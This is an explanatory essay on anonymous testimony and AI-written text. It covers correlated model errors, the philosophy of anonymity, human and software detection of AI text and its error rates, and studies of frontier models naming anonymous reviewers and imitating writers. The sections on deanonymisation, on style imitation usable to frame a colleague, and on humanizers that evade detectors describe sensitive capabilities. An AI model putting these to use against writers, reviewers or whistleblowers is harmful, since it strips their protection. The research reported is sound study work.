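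*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

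The same pattern appears in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

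Statisticians convert such correlations into an effective number of independent voters, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation of their errors. By this measure, the three models that Hossain and colleagues tested count as about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven companies that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The nine counted as about 2.2 independent voters, and at the correlation Kohli measured, an unlimited number of such models would count as only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

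Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Some of the questions were ambiguous, but this doesn't explain much of the result, because the models were worth only 2.7 independent votes even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed. Panels of ten people were worth about four to six votes in the same tests, so human judges aren't fully independent either. The human estimate may be too high, because Kohli drew the panels from the same people whose majority defined the right answer.

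The effective number of votes measures lost information, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how accurate a majority will be. A majority vote of their three models was right 93.3% of the time, little better than the 92% average for a single model and well below the 98.2% expected if the models' errors had been independent. A reader may therefore have good reason to believe one of these models, but gains little by asking the other two.

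We can apply these measurements to the swimming pool example. Suppose three sources are each right 90% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.56, and all three report the closure. In the jury model from *Unanimously Bullish*, their agreement raises the probability that the pool is closed from 50% to about 95%. A reader who mistook the sources for independent ones would put it at 99.9%. She would think the risk of error was about one in 730 when it was about one in 20.

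More varied sources help. When Hossain and colleagues added five much weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But a reader comparing unsigned pages cannot choose a varied panel, because she doesn't know which models wrote them.

### Track records and the cost of lying

A reader who knows which texts come from the same author can learn how reliable that author is. Suppose she thinks a local blogger is equally likely to be reliable, with 90% of his reports true, or uninformative, with 50% true. His first report then has a 70% chance of being true. Each report she checks and finds true multiplies the odds that he is reliable by 1.8 (0.9/0.5), so five true reports raise those odds from even to about 19 to 1. His next report then has an 88% chance of being true, or 77% if one of the five had been false.

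A reader who checks five unsigned pages learns only about unsigned pages in general, and not much about a sixth, which might have a different author. This matters most to reductionists, who require positive reasons for believing testimony. Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and testimonial warrant*, argues that reductionism requires people who testify to give up some of their anonymity, and that anti-reductionism doesn't.

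An author nobody can trace also has less to lose by lying. In *Anonymous Assertions*, Goldberg (2013) explains that the pressure on a speaker to be careful grows with the severity of the penalty and the chance of being found out. If a fake review is worth £100 to its writer and exposure would cost her £1,000, she can expect to lose money when the chance of exposure is above one in ten. If she is confident that nobody can connect her to the review, the size of the penalty hardly matters. Goldberg thinks even scrupulous people may exaggerate a little more when nobody will check.

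Goldberg does not count every unknown author as anonymous. He imagines Sally, who publishes a book with her name on the cover, but none of her readers look at the cover. She isn't anonymous, because she has hidden nothing and they could easily find out who she is. Her readers can't use her track record until they check her name, but she still has a reason to be accurate. Someone who signs an article that a model drafted has a reason to be accurate too.

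People normally expect a speaker to be able to back up what she says, but if she is anonymous, both she and her audience know that nobody can make her do so. Goldberg concludes that someone who hears a claim face to face may be entitled to believe it, while an equally well-informed person who reads the same claim from the same speaker on an anonymous page is not. The reader has a general reason for doubt, which can be overcome only by a specific reason to believe that claim.

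A reader who doesn't know who wrote a text has fewer ways to notice that something is wrong with it. Goldberg asks his readers to imagine finding a coherent, well-written website about a place they know nothing about, with no sign of who wrote it or whether anyone monitors it, and asks whether they would notice if someone had made it all up. Someone listening to a stranger in the street can at least see whether he looks nervous.

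### Truths that people will only tell anonymously

Anonymity makes lying easier, but it also lets some people tell the truth who otherwise would not, so requiring authors to sign their work would not leave everyone better informed. Frost-Arnold, in *Trustworthiness and Truth*, gives the example of people in Mexico who used Twitter to report on drug cartel violence when killers were targeting citizen journalists. Another example is HarassMap, an Egyptian project that let women report street harassment anonymously in a society that often dismissed such complaints or blamed the women themselves.

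In the model, a rule that made everyone sign might increase the share of reliable sources from 50% to 90%. Each report would then be worth 86% instead of 70%. But if the rule frightened off the only witness to a shooting, readers would have no report of it.

Frost-Arnold argues that unmasking every author would prevent some corrections, because the people who most fear being identified may be the ones who can see what others have got wrong. Unmasking only suspicious authors has a similar drawback. Surprising claims attract the most suspicion, so people who need to stay anonymous will avoid making them, even when the claims are true and important. Anonymity can also get a truthful writer a fairer hearing, since a reader who doesn't know that the writer is a woman is less likely to dismiss what she says because of her gender.

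Frost-Arnold also discusses a case that points the other way. In 2011 a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus* described the life of Amina Arraf, a Syrian-American lesbian, during the Syrian uprising. Western reporters treated her as a hero. When the blog announced that armed men had kidnapped her, thousands of people joined a campaign to free her. Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh, had invented her and written the blog. After he was exposed, people began to doubt real activists in the Middle East.

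Nobody has shown that anonymity does more good than harm overall, and Frost-Arnold doesn't claim that accountability is worthless. Anonymous abuse can drive away the same vulnerable people whom anonymity is supposed to protect, so anonymity's effects depend heavily on how each community handles such abuse. Her argument is most convincing where powerful people would punish a witness for telling the truth, and it lends little support to anonymous hotel reviews.

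### What can take the author's place

People do learn a great deal from writers they can't identify. They can do so because something else does part of the author's job.

In a newspaper, the publisher vouches for what an unnamed author writes. *The Economist* prints most of its articles without bylines, and few of its readers seem to mind. Even when an article in the *New York Times* has a byline, as Magnus points out, most readers know nothing about the reporter and believe the article because of the paper. The paper has a track record and a reputation to protect, and an editor answers for what it prints. Goldberg calls the more general arrangement a security wall. A person or group hides the speaker's identity but lets through only claims it is willing to stand behind. Newspapers do this when they quote an official who has asked them not to name her. The arrangement is only as reliable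 as the publisher, and a masthead doesn't guarantee a reliable one, since the *Argonaut*, the outlet with invented reporters, had one too.

Academic journals use a similar arrangement in blind peer review. The referees and the author don't know each other's names, but the editor knows both. Hiding the author's name makes it harder for referees to favour famous colleagues or mark down people they are prejudiced against. The referees lose fairly little information, because they can examine the method and reasoning for themselves. But they usually can't check that the experiment took place, so they rely on the author's honesty. The journal prints the author's name when it publishes the paper, so that someone can answer for it.

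Wikipedia articles have no known author and no editor who approves them. Fallis argues that readers can trust the process that produces the articles, as they do with any encyclopedia. Anyone can correct a mistake or read an article's full history and the arguments behind it. In 2005, reviewers for the journal *Nature* compared science articles and found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in the matching articles of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Fallis thinks it is fairer to compare Wikipedia with the free websites people would read if it didn't exist, and that it would do better against those.

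Magnus agrees that Wikipedia is often good, but points out that its quality varies more than *Britannica*'s. He tested the correction process by inserting 28 small falsehoods into biographies of philosophers, and other users removed or flagged 10 of them within 48 hours. He also argues that corrections can make the remaining errors harder to spot, because editors remove the claims that look wrong and leave the plausible ones. If nine in ten of the claims people add are false, and editors remove 95% of the false ones and none of the true ones, nearly a third of the claims that survive will be false but plausible.

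Fallis replies that a claim that looks absurd to one reader may fool another, so removing it still protects some readers. Both philosophers were writing about the Wikipedia of the 2000s, so their figures are a poor guide to its accuracy now. But Magnus's arithmetic applies to any site that relies on corrections. The more false claims people add, the more go uncorrected, and language models have made plausible claims much easier to produce.

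A writer who always uses the same pseudonym can build a track record without revealing her identity. In the model, the blogger's reports rose from 70% to 88% because the reader could tell that they came from the same person, even without knowing his real name. An established pseudonym is also worth protecting, although its owner can abandon it if things go badly. Fallis describes software that gives Wikipedia's contributors a reputation based on how long their edits last, whatever they call themselves.

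A pseudonym only helps readers judge a text if somebody checks what its owner says. The blogger Amina Arraf wrote under one name for four months, but few of her readers could check her stories. The hoax began to unravel when a gay Syrian, writing as Daniel Nassar, asked lesbians in Syria about her and found nobody who had met her.

Sometimes a reader needs neither the author's name nor a substitute for it, because she can check the claim herself. Goldberg accepts that she may reasonably believe an anonymous claim on a subject she knows well, if it is the kind of claim that only a knowledgeable person would be likely to get right. Fluent language models have weakened that argument, but readers can still check claims directly. Anyone who doubts the page about the swimming pool, for example, can look up the council's minutes.

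## How well can people and software tell who wrote a text?

A reader who can't check a claim may try to work out from the words who wrote it. When researchers show people a text and ask whether a person or an AI model wrote it, most do only slightly better than chance. People who often use models for their own writing do much better, and the best detection software is nearly always right about text that nobody has tried to disguise. In November 2026 researchers showed that some models can also name the individual who wrote an unsigned text, if that person has published enough online.

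### Most readers are close to guessing

In an early set of experiments, people could barely tell whether a person or a language model had written a text. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb hosts' pages. Some were written by people and the rest by language models of the time. In the three main experiments, participants identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time. They did no better when they were offered money for right answers or told after each answer whether they were right.

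Participants tended to attribute grammatical errors to a model, although errors were more common in the human descriptions. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human writer, although these did not help distinguish human from AI writing. When the researchers selected AI-written descriptions that fitted these expectations, participants judged 66% of them to be human, compared with 52% of the descriptions that people had written.

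More recent studies of ordinary readers are only a little more encouraging. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked 1,054 participants to rate news fragments on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and the ratings for AI and human text hardly differed. The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about 98% of the fragments were AI-written, leaving very little human writing for comparison. The reported totals are also hard to reconcile. The paper says everyone judged at least five fragments, but 2,318 judgments come to only about two per person.

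Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used a better-balanced set of 500 texts in ten genres, half by people and half by models. Their 214 participants were right about 59% of the time. Two detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

### Readers who do better

Some people are far more accurate than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid readers to judge whether English non-fiction articles were written by a person or by AI, and to explain each decision. Four readers who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five others, who often used models for editing or copywriting, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of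 300 articles, which included AI text that software had reworded to disguise it.

The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word and of a neutral tone. The experienced readers recognised particular words that language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings.

The result shows that such readers exist but not how common they are, because the researchers noticed one excellent reader in their first group and then looked for others with similar habits. Individuals were also much less reliable than the panel. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. An editor who trusts her own judgment can't assume that she would do as well as a majority vote of five good readers.

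Some readers can also recognize machine-written text in languages other than English. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, tested 19 people on texts in nine languages. All were native speakers who studied or worked with language models. Their accuracy averaged 87.6%, ranging from 100% on Russian news to about 50% on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. They noticed that human-written texts contained more exact names, dates and numbers, and more local and cultural detail.

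Several things explain why these results differ so much from those for ordinary readers:

- **Expertise.** Practice helps most when it comes with corrections. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, found that Czech speakers were right 55% of the time without feedback and 65% with it. Without feedback, they were wrong more often than right when they felt most certain.
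- **Genre and length.** Tweets and dating profiles give a reader little to go on. Wikipedia is hard for a different reason, which is that models learn from so much of it.
- **Task.** Most of Wang and colleagues' tests showed a human text beside an AI text and asked which was which. Someone reading a web page has nothing to compare it with.
- **Model.** A more capable model is not always harder to spot. One Italian reader recognised 88% of the news stories by a small Italian model and 100% of those by GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's Arabic tweets were more convincing than a smaller model's.

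The experiments by Russell and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used models that are now about two years old, such as GPT-4o. Skilled readers may be just as good at recognizing text from newer models, but these experiments can't show whether they are.

### What detectors catch and miss

A detector gives each text a score, and its user picks a threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A higher threshold lowers the **false-positive rate**, the share of human-written texts it wrongly labels as AI-written, but tends to raise the **false-negative rate**, the share of AI-written texts it misses. Someone who accuses students of cheating should care most about false positives, while someone keeping fake reviews off a website may worry more about false negatives.

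*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on 1,992 passages, including news, novels, reviews and résumés. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate at or below 0.5% and still catch AI text reliably. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, did well on longer passages but had trouble with very short ones and with text from "humanizers", tools that reword AI text to disguise it. The open-source detector was much worse. According to BFI's research brief of the same title (2025), it mislabeled up to 78% of human text as AI-written.

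In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors on text from newer models. Its human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. It then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write comparable passages. Each model wrote some passages from a short request, such as one for a story about a lost dog, and others by reading five passages by a particular author and imitating the style.

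| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain AI text missed | Style-imitating AI text missed | Style-imitating scientific text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The detectors almost always caught plain AI text. They missed 10 to 18% of the imitations overall, and about a quarter or more of those in scientific writing. Pangram missed nearly half of Gemini's scientific imitations, although there were only 33 of them. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as catches would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

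A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages may still make some on others. If its true false-positive rate were 0.6%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors on 495 independent passages. At that rate, a university that checks 100,000 essays a year could wrongly flag 600.

Other detectors may be much worse than these three. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that others in the same test failed on every human text. It also warns that a detector can avoid false accusations by failing to flag a lot of AI text.

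### Why no detector can be perfect

Better software might catch more of the imitations, but not necessarily all of them. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that the limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a person or a model. For each possible text, let *h* be the probability that the human source produces it and *a* the probability that the AI source does. The best possible detector compares the exact values of *h* and *a* and picks the likelier source. It is wrong when the less likely source wrote the text, so each possible text adds ½ min(*h*, *a*) to its average error.

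To add this up over all texts, note that min(*h*, *a*) = ½(*h* + *a* − |*h* − *a*|), and that the probabilities for each source sum to 1. The result is

lowest average error = ½(1 − TV), where TV = ½ Σ |*h* − *a*|

TV stands for total variation, which measures how much the distributions of human and AI text differ. It ranges from 0, where the distributions are identical and no detector can beat a coin toss, to 1, where no text could come from both sources and a perfect detector is possible.

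Suppose every essay is plain, average or quirky. People write these 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and a model writes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The total variation distance (TV) is then ½(0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4. The best detector calls plain essays AI-written and quirky ones human, and guesses about the average ones. If half the essays are AI-written, it is wrong 30% of the time. No detector can do better unless it uses some other feature of the essays.

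The formula also lets us use a detector's error rates to find a minimum for TV, because any detector's false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to at least 1 − TV. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram flagged none of the human scientific passages and missed 25% of the imitations. If those rates hold more widely, TV for that comparison is at least 0.75, and the best possible detector would have an average error of at most 12.5%. For plain AI text, TV must be close to 1. Models and people evidently still write quite differently unless someone asks a model to sound like a particular person, which brings the two distributions closer.

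In the study by Kalashnikova and colleagues, people got 59% right and detectors got 88%, so the texts contained evidence that most people weren't using. A reader's failure to tell texts apart therefore doesn't show that the texts are indistinguishable.

Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human writing. A schoolchild in an exam and a scientist working in a second language write very differently, and models change every few months, so a detector that separates one pair of sources well may do badly on another. Longer texts can help, and they never make the best possible detector less accurate. A teacher can also gather evidence from outside the text, for instance by asking a student to defend her argument. Watermarks or signed records of how a text was written would add more evidence.

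### What a flag means

Schnell points out that when a detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated", the number might be an estimate of how much of the essay is AI-written, or a score that the software has merely converted to a percentage. An instructor who sees it will probably assume instead that there is a 98% chance that a model wrote the essay.

A detector's flag is easy to misread because the chance that it is right depends on the base rate, the share of essays in the group that are AI-written, as well as on the detector's accuracy. A detector might flag 95% of AI-written essays (its sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of human-written ones (its specificity). If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, it will flag 95 of the 100 AI-written essays and 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, will be right. If half of the essays are AI-written, it will flag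 4,750 of them and 250 human-written essays, and 95% of the flags will be right.

Better detectors make this problem much smaller. The table gives the chance that a flagged essay is AI-written, assuming the detector catches 95% of AI-written essays.

| False-positive rate | 1% of essays AI-written | 10% AI-written | 50% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 95% | 99.5% |
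| 0.01% | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To use the table, an instructor needs the false-positive rate for essays like her students', which she seldom has, and the base rate, which she doesn't know. Even a correct flag shows only that a model probably supplied the wording, and the rules of her course may allow that.

A detector can also mislead when it labels a text human-written. Suppose people wrote half of a batch of scientific articles, and models imitating them wrote the other half. If a detector clears every human article but misses a quarter of the AI-written ones, one in five of the articles it clears will be AI-written.

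### Writers whom detectors wrongly accuse

AI detectors wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%.

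Several of those detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict each successive word. Perplexity tends to be low in AI text, but also in writing by people with a limited vocabulary in a second language, so a low score doesn't reliably identify AI text.

The 61.3% figure is outdated as an error rate for current detectors. Later researchers built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no sign of bias against non-native writers. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), but it was assessing its own product. The best independent results come from Epoch AI, which took its human passages from well-known authors, so its low false-positive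 rates are little evidence of how detectors treat students who are still learning English.

Style still affects detectors' scores, even when the author and content stay the same. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared scores for 135,389 academic documents before and after professional English editing. Editing raised the scores from some detectors and lowered those from others, and the change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

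The danger is greatest when an institution uses a free detector on a language it wasn't built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested public detectors on Kazakh, and one flagged 81% of the human passages as AI. That detector did worse than chance, usually giving human text a more AI-like score than AI text. Autistic writers may face a similar problem, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

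### General-purpose models as detectors

The most capable general-purpose models can now detect AI-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one document at a time and a written prompt, with no web access, tools or samples of anyone's writing. The researchers asked the models who had written the wording and, separately, who had supplied the ideas. In a test on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as the latest version of the detector Pangram. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none.

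Some of those collections may have been in the models' training data, so the team also used newer material. On 200 recent stories, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 recent news articles, the leading models' results matched Pangram's 93 to 98% of the time.

One of the paper's twelve authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, and both companies supported the research with awards. This is a possible conflict of interest in the comparison of detectors, where both companies' products did well. It matters less in the rest of the study, where the strongest model was Claude Fable 5.2, from their competitor Anthropic.

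This ability is recent. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about the wording 55% of the time, while Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time. The team remarks that *Granta* was not naive to ask Claude about Jamir Nazir's story, "but just a few months early". That doesn't make Claude's verdict correct, since it came from an earlier model and the Commonwealth Foundation later cleared Nazir.

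The models did worse on mixed text. When a person supplied the ideas and a model supplied the wording, the leading commercial models labelled the wording as AI-written in only 77 to 81% of cases. Part of the shortfall comes from the team's strict definition, which counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI wording. In one collection, the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words. Many readers would call such a text human, but a model that did so would be marked wrong.

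Models can also often identify which company's model wrote a text. The team generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 identified the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. No model did better than 35% on texts from the other eight developers. The strongest models attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude, which fits Anthropic's report that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output. Identifying the exact model is much harder. Fable 5.2 did so for one of 1,792 texts by models from 2026, so someone tracing an error to a particular new model would get little help.

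### Naming the person

The study also tested whether models could identify who wrote 15,136 anonymous reviews for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had 3,342 reviewers. The reviews and their writers' names were never made public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study who had been the conference's programme co-chair, ran these tests himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Given only a review's text, Fable 5.2 named the right person 55% of the time, or for about 8,400 reviews. Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, was right 49% of the time.

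Success depended heavily on how much a model had probably learned about the writer in training. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they asked each model to rate its familiarity with the writer's name from 0 to 3. They also used public measures, such as how much the writer posted on Reddit.

| Texts | Little-known writers Fable 5.2 named | Well-known writers Fable 5.2 named |
|---|---|---|
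| ICML reviews | 0% (familiarity rated 0) | 76% (familiarity rated 3) |
| Reddit comments | 2% (no recent activity in that forum) | 69% (over 500 posts there in a year) |
| Stories | 4% (no profile on the book site Goodreads) | 100% (over 10,000 ratings there) |

The models seem to use both what people write about and how they write. In one test, Opus 5.5 saw only five keywords describing a new paper's topic and had to suggest two researchers who worked on it. It named an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% when it saw the title and abstract. When it read the full text and had to say who wrote it, it named an author in 76% of cases. Reviewers are easier to identify when they cite their own papers. In a set of public reviews, Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who did this, compared with 17% of those who didn't.

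Someone using a model in this way can also use its stated confidence to judge which answers to believe. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. The other 13% of those answers named the wrong person, who might have a hard time proving that she didn't write the text.

Rewording a text with AI only partly protects its author. In a separate set of private reviews, it cut two models' success rate at identifying the writer from about 41% to 15%, but it made little difference for stories and papers. AI companies could make their models refuse to identify writers, and sometimes the models do refuse. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the interface for software developers.

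### What is left of anonymity

Weinberg's *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (2026) brought the study to philosophers' attention. Journals and conferences promise reviewers anonymity so that they can criticise a powerful colleague's work without fear of retaliation. People who reviewed for ICML in 2020 could not have known that a model would be able to identify them six years later, and anyone who kept a copy of a review can now try it. When Daumé gave Fable 5.2 the conference's published list of reviewers, the model's success rate on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%.

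Junior reviewers have the most to fear from retaliation, and for now they are harder to identify. In the private reviews, Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer in 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior contributors and 23% of those by the other four. That protection lasts only until they publish more or a later model learns more about them.

Whistleblowers are in a similar position. A whistleblower who has written little in public is fairly safe from a model that works from a single text, but her employer has a list of staff and years of their emails. Desai and colleagues didn't test such a case, but the ICML list shows how much it helps to narrow the set of possible authors.

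Pseudonyms are also less secure than they were. The system described in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) picks out identifying details from people's posts and searches for matching accounts elsewhere. In the most successful tests, it correctly matched 68% of the accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were right. The best method without a language model found almost none. Pseudonymous bloggers earn readers' trust by writing a lot under one name, which also gives such a system more material to use.

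A model that can recognise a writer can sometimes imitate her too. Desai and colleagues tested this with 166 Reddit users whom Opus 5.5 rated as familiar and had already identified from their real comments. They gave the model each username and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. For 74 of the users, Opus 5.5 then attributed at least one of the imitations to the real user. Someone could use the same method to make a leak look as if an innocent colleague had written it.

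A newspaper can still protect a source by paraphrasing her, which leaves none of her prose to analyse. But if only three people knew the facts, her employer can guess who she is from those facts alone.

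## How do readers judge a text when they are unsure who wrote it?

Most people who get an email read it and form an opinion of the sender without checking whether a language model wrote it. Experiments suggest that these readers are too trusting, because they hardly consider that a model might have written the message. Once something makes them think about AI, they become more critical of writers, but they have no good way to tell which ones deserve the criticism.

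### What readers assume by default

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 American adults to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex. Depending on the participant, Alex was a friend saying thank you, a stranger applying to be a nanny, an applicant for a job as a data analyst, or a colleague commenting on a marketing project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. The researchers told one group nothing about how Alex had produced the message. They told a second group that Alex had written every word, a third that a chatbot had generated the whole text, and a fourth that it could be either. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined the ratings into one score, with 0 as the average across all participants.

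| What the researchers told participants | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.43 |
| Alex wrote the email | +0.39 |
| It could be either | +0.13 |
| A chatbot generated the email | −0.94 |

People thought far less of Alex when they knew a chatbot had written the email. The gap between the second and third groups was 1.69 standard deviations, and psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 large. But people who heard nothing about AI liked Alex about as much as those who heard that Alex had written every word. The difference was 0.07 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

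Zhu and Molnar use a simple model to estimate how likely readers thought it was that a chatbot had written the email. They assume that an unsure reader averages the impressions she would have of a known human writer (*H*) and a known AI user (*A*), weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If her actual impression is *U*, the probability she gives to AI is (*H* − *U*) / (*H* − *A*). This probability is about 19% for the group told it could be either. For the group told nothing, it is roughly zero, and only about 6% at the upper edge of the margin of error.

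Zhu and Molnar think that even the 19% shows misplaced confidence, because 46% of participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. That comparison is a little unfair, since someone who occasionally uses AI still writes most of her messages herself. Participants reported using it this way on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, so a guess of 19% may have been about right in November 2024. When nobody mentioned AI, people made the clearer mistake of acting as if the chance of its use were close to zero.

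The researchers repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and a text apologising for a cancelled dinner. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. Participants who heard nothing about AI assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a confirmed human writer. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect others of using it, which surprised Molnar.

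Both experiments used imaginary situations, where a wrong guess had no consequences, and the second is now more than a year old. Someone hiring a real nanny in late 2026 might be warier than the participants were.

### The penalty for disclosure

Readers seem to mark AI users down for reasons other than bad prose. In an experiment published by Cambridge University Press in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had people rate short stories by humans and by AI, with author labels that were sometimes false. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026), the 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that only four in ten could correctly identify the chatbot's stories, and that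 AI stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings.

*Bot or not*, a preprint on the same question, describes an experiment in which 1,498 people each read one story. Here too, those who read the AI-generated story liked it more than others liked the human-written one, but readers liked either story more when told that a person wrote it. Different people saw different labels, so the experiment shows that a label affects first impressions, but not that readers change their minds when they learn who wrote a story.

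In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 Japanese participants read texts such as an apology, a news report and a passage from a novel, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. Trust in the author fell, along with ratings of competence, caring and likability, and the fall was larger when the stated percentage was higher. Trust fell most for personal writing, such as letters of thanks or encouragement. One reader of an apology that was supposedly 10% AI wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere".

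A model had actually written every sentence, and the researchers had chosen at random which ones to highlight. Some participants complained that the text now seemed mechanical. One thought that AI had handled the technical parts and the human the emotional ones. Others, told that AI had written 0% of the text, praised the author's intelligence and sincerity. So at least some of what readers take for a machine's style comes from their belief about the author. The size of the change is harder to judge, because people who are asked the same questions again right after a revelation may feel that they are expected to change their answers.

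The penalty is smaller when a person has used AI only for help, and it sometimes disappears. *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, by Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, describes an experiment in which 547 participants read a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT, presented as either a work email or a social media post. They rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

| How JT produced the text | Trust, social media post | Trust, work email |
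|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| With AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| Entirely with AI | 4.15 | 4.11 |

For the work email, the small difference between writing alone and writing with AI help was not statistically significant. People may see such help as ordinary in an office, like using a spellchecker. Genre also matters in fiction. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that people were less absorbed in contemporary stories when they thought an AI had written them, but this was not the case for science fiction.

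Most of the evidence still points to a penalty for disclosing AI use. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) reports thirteen experiments on people such as professors, analysts and designers. In all of them, people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. The loss of trust was smaller among readers who viewed AI favourably.

Zhu and Molnar's second experiment helps explain why. Participants who knew that a chatbot had written a message thought the sender had made less effort and that the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These two beliefs accounted for the whole penalty. A friend learns something from a thank-you letter partly because it took time to write, and a generated one could have taken ten seconds.

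### Why honest writers lose

Readers usually trust writers who keep quiet about using AI as much as those who wrote every word themselves, but they trust writers less if they admit using it. Molnar told Dolan that heavy users come across as more articulate and polished "unless they admit that they used AI," and asked why they would.

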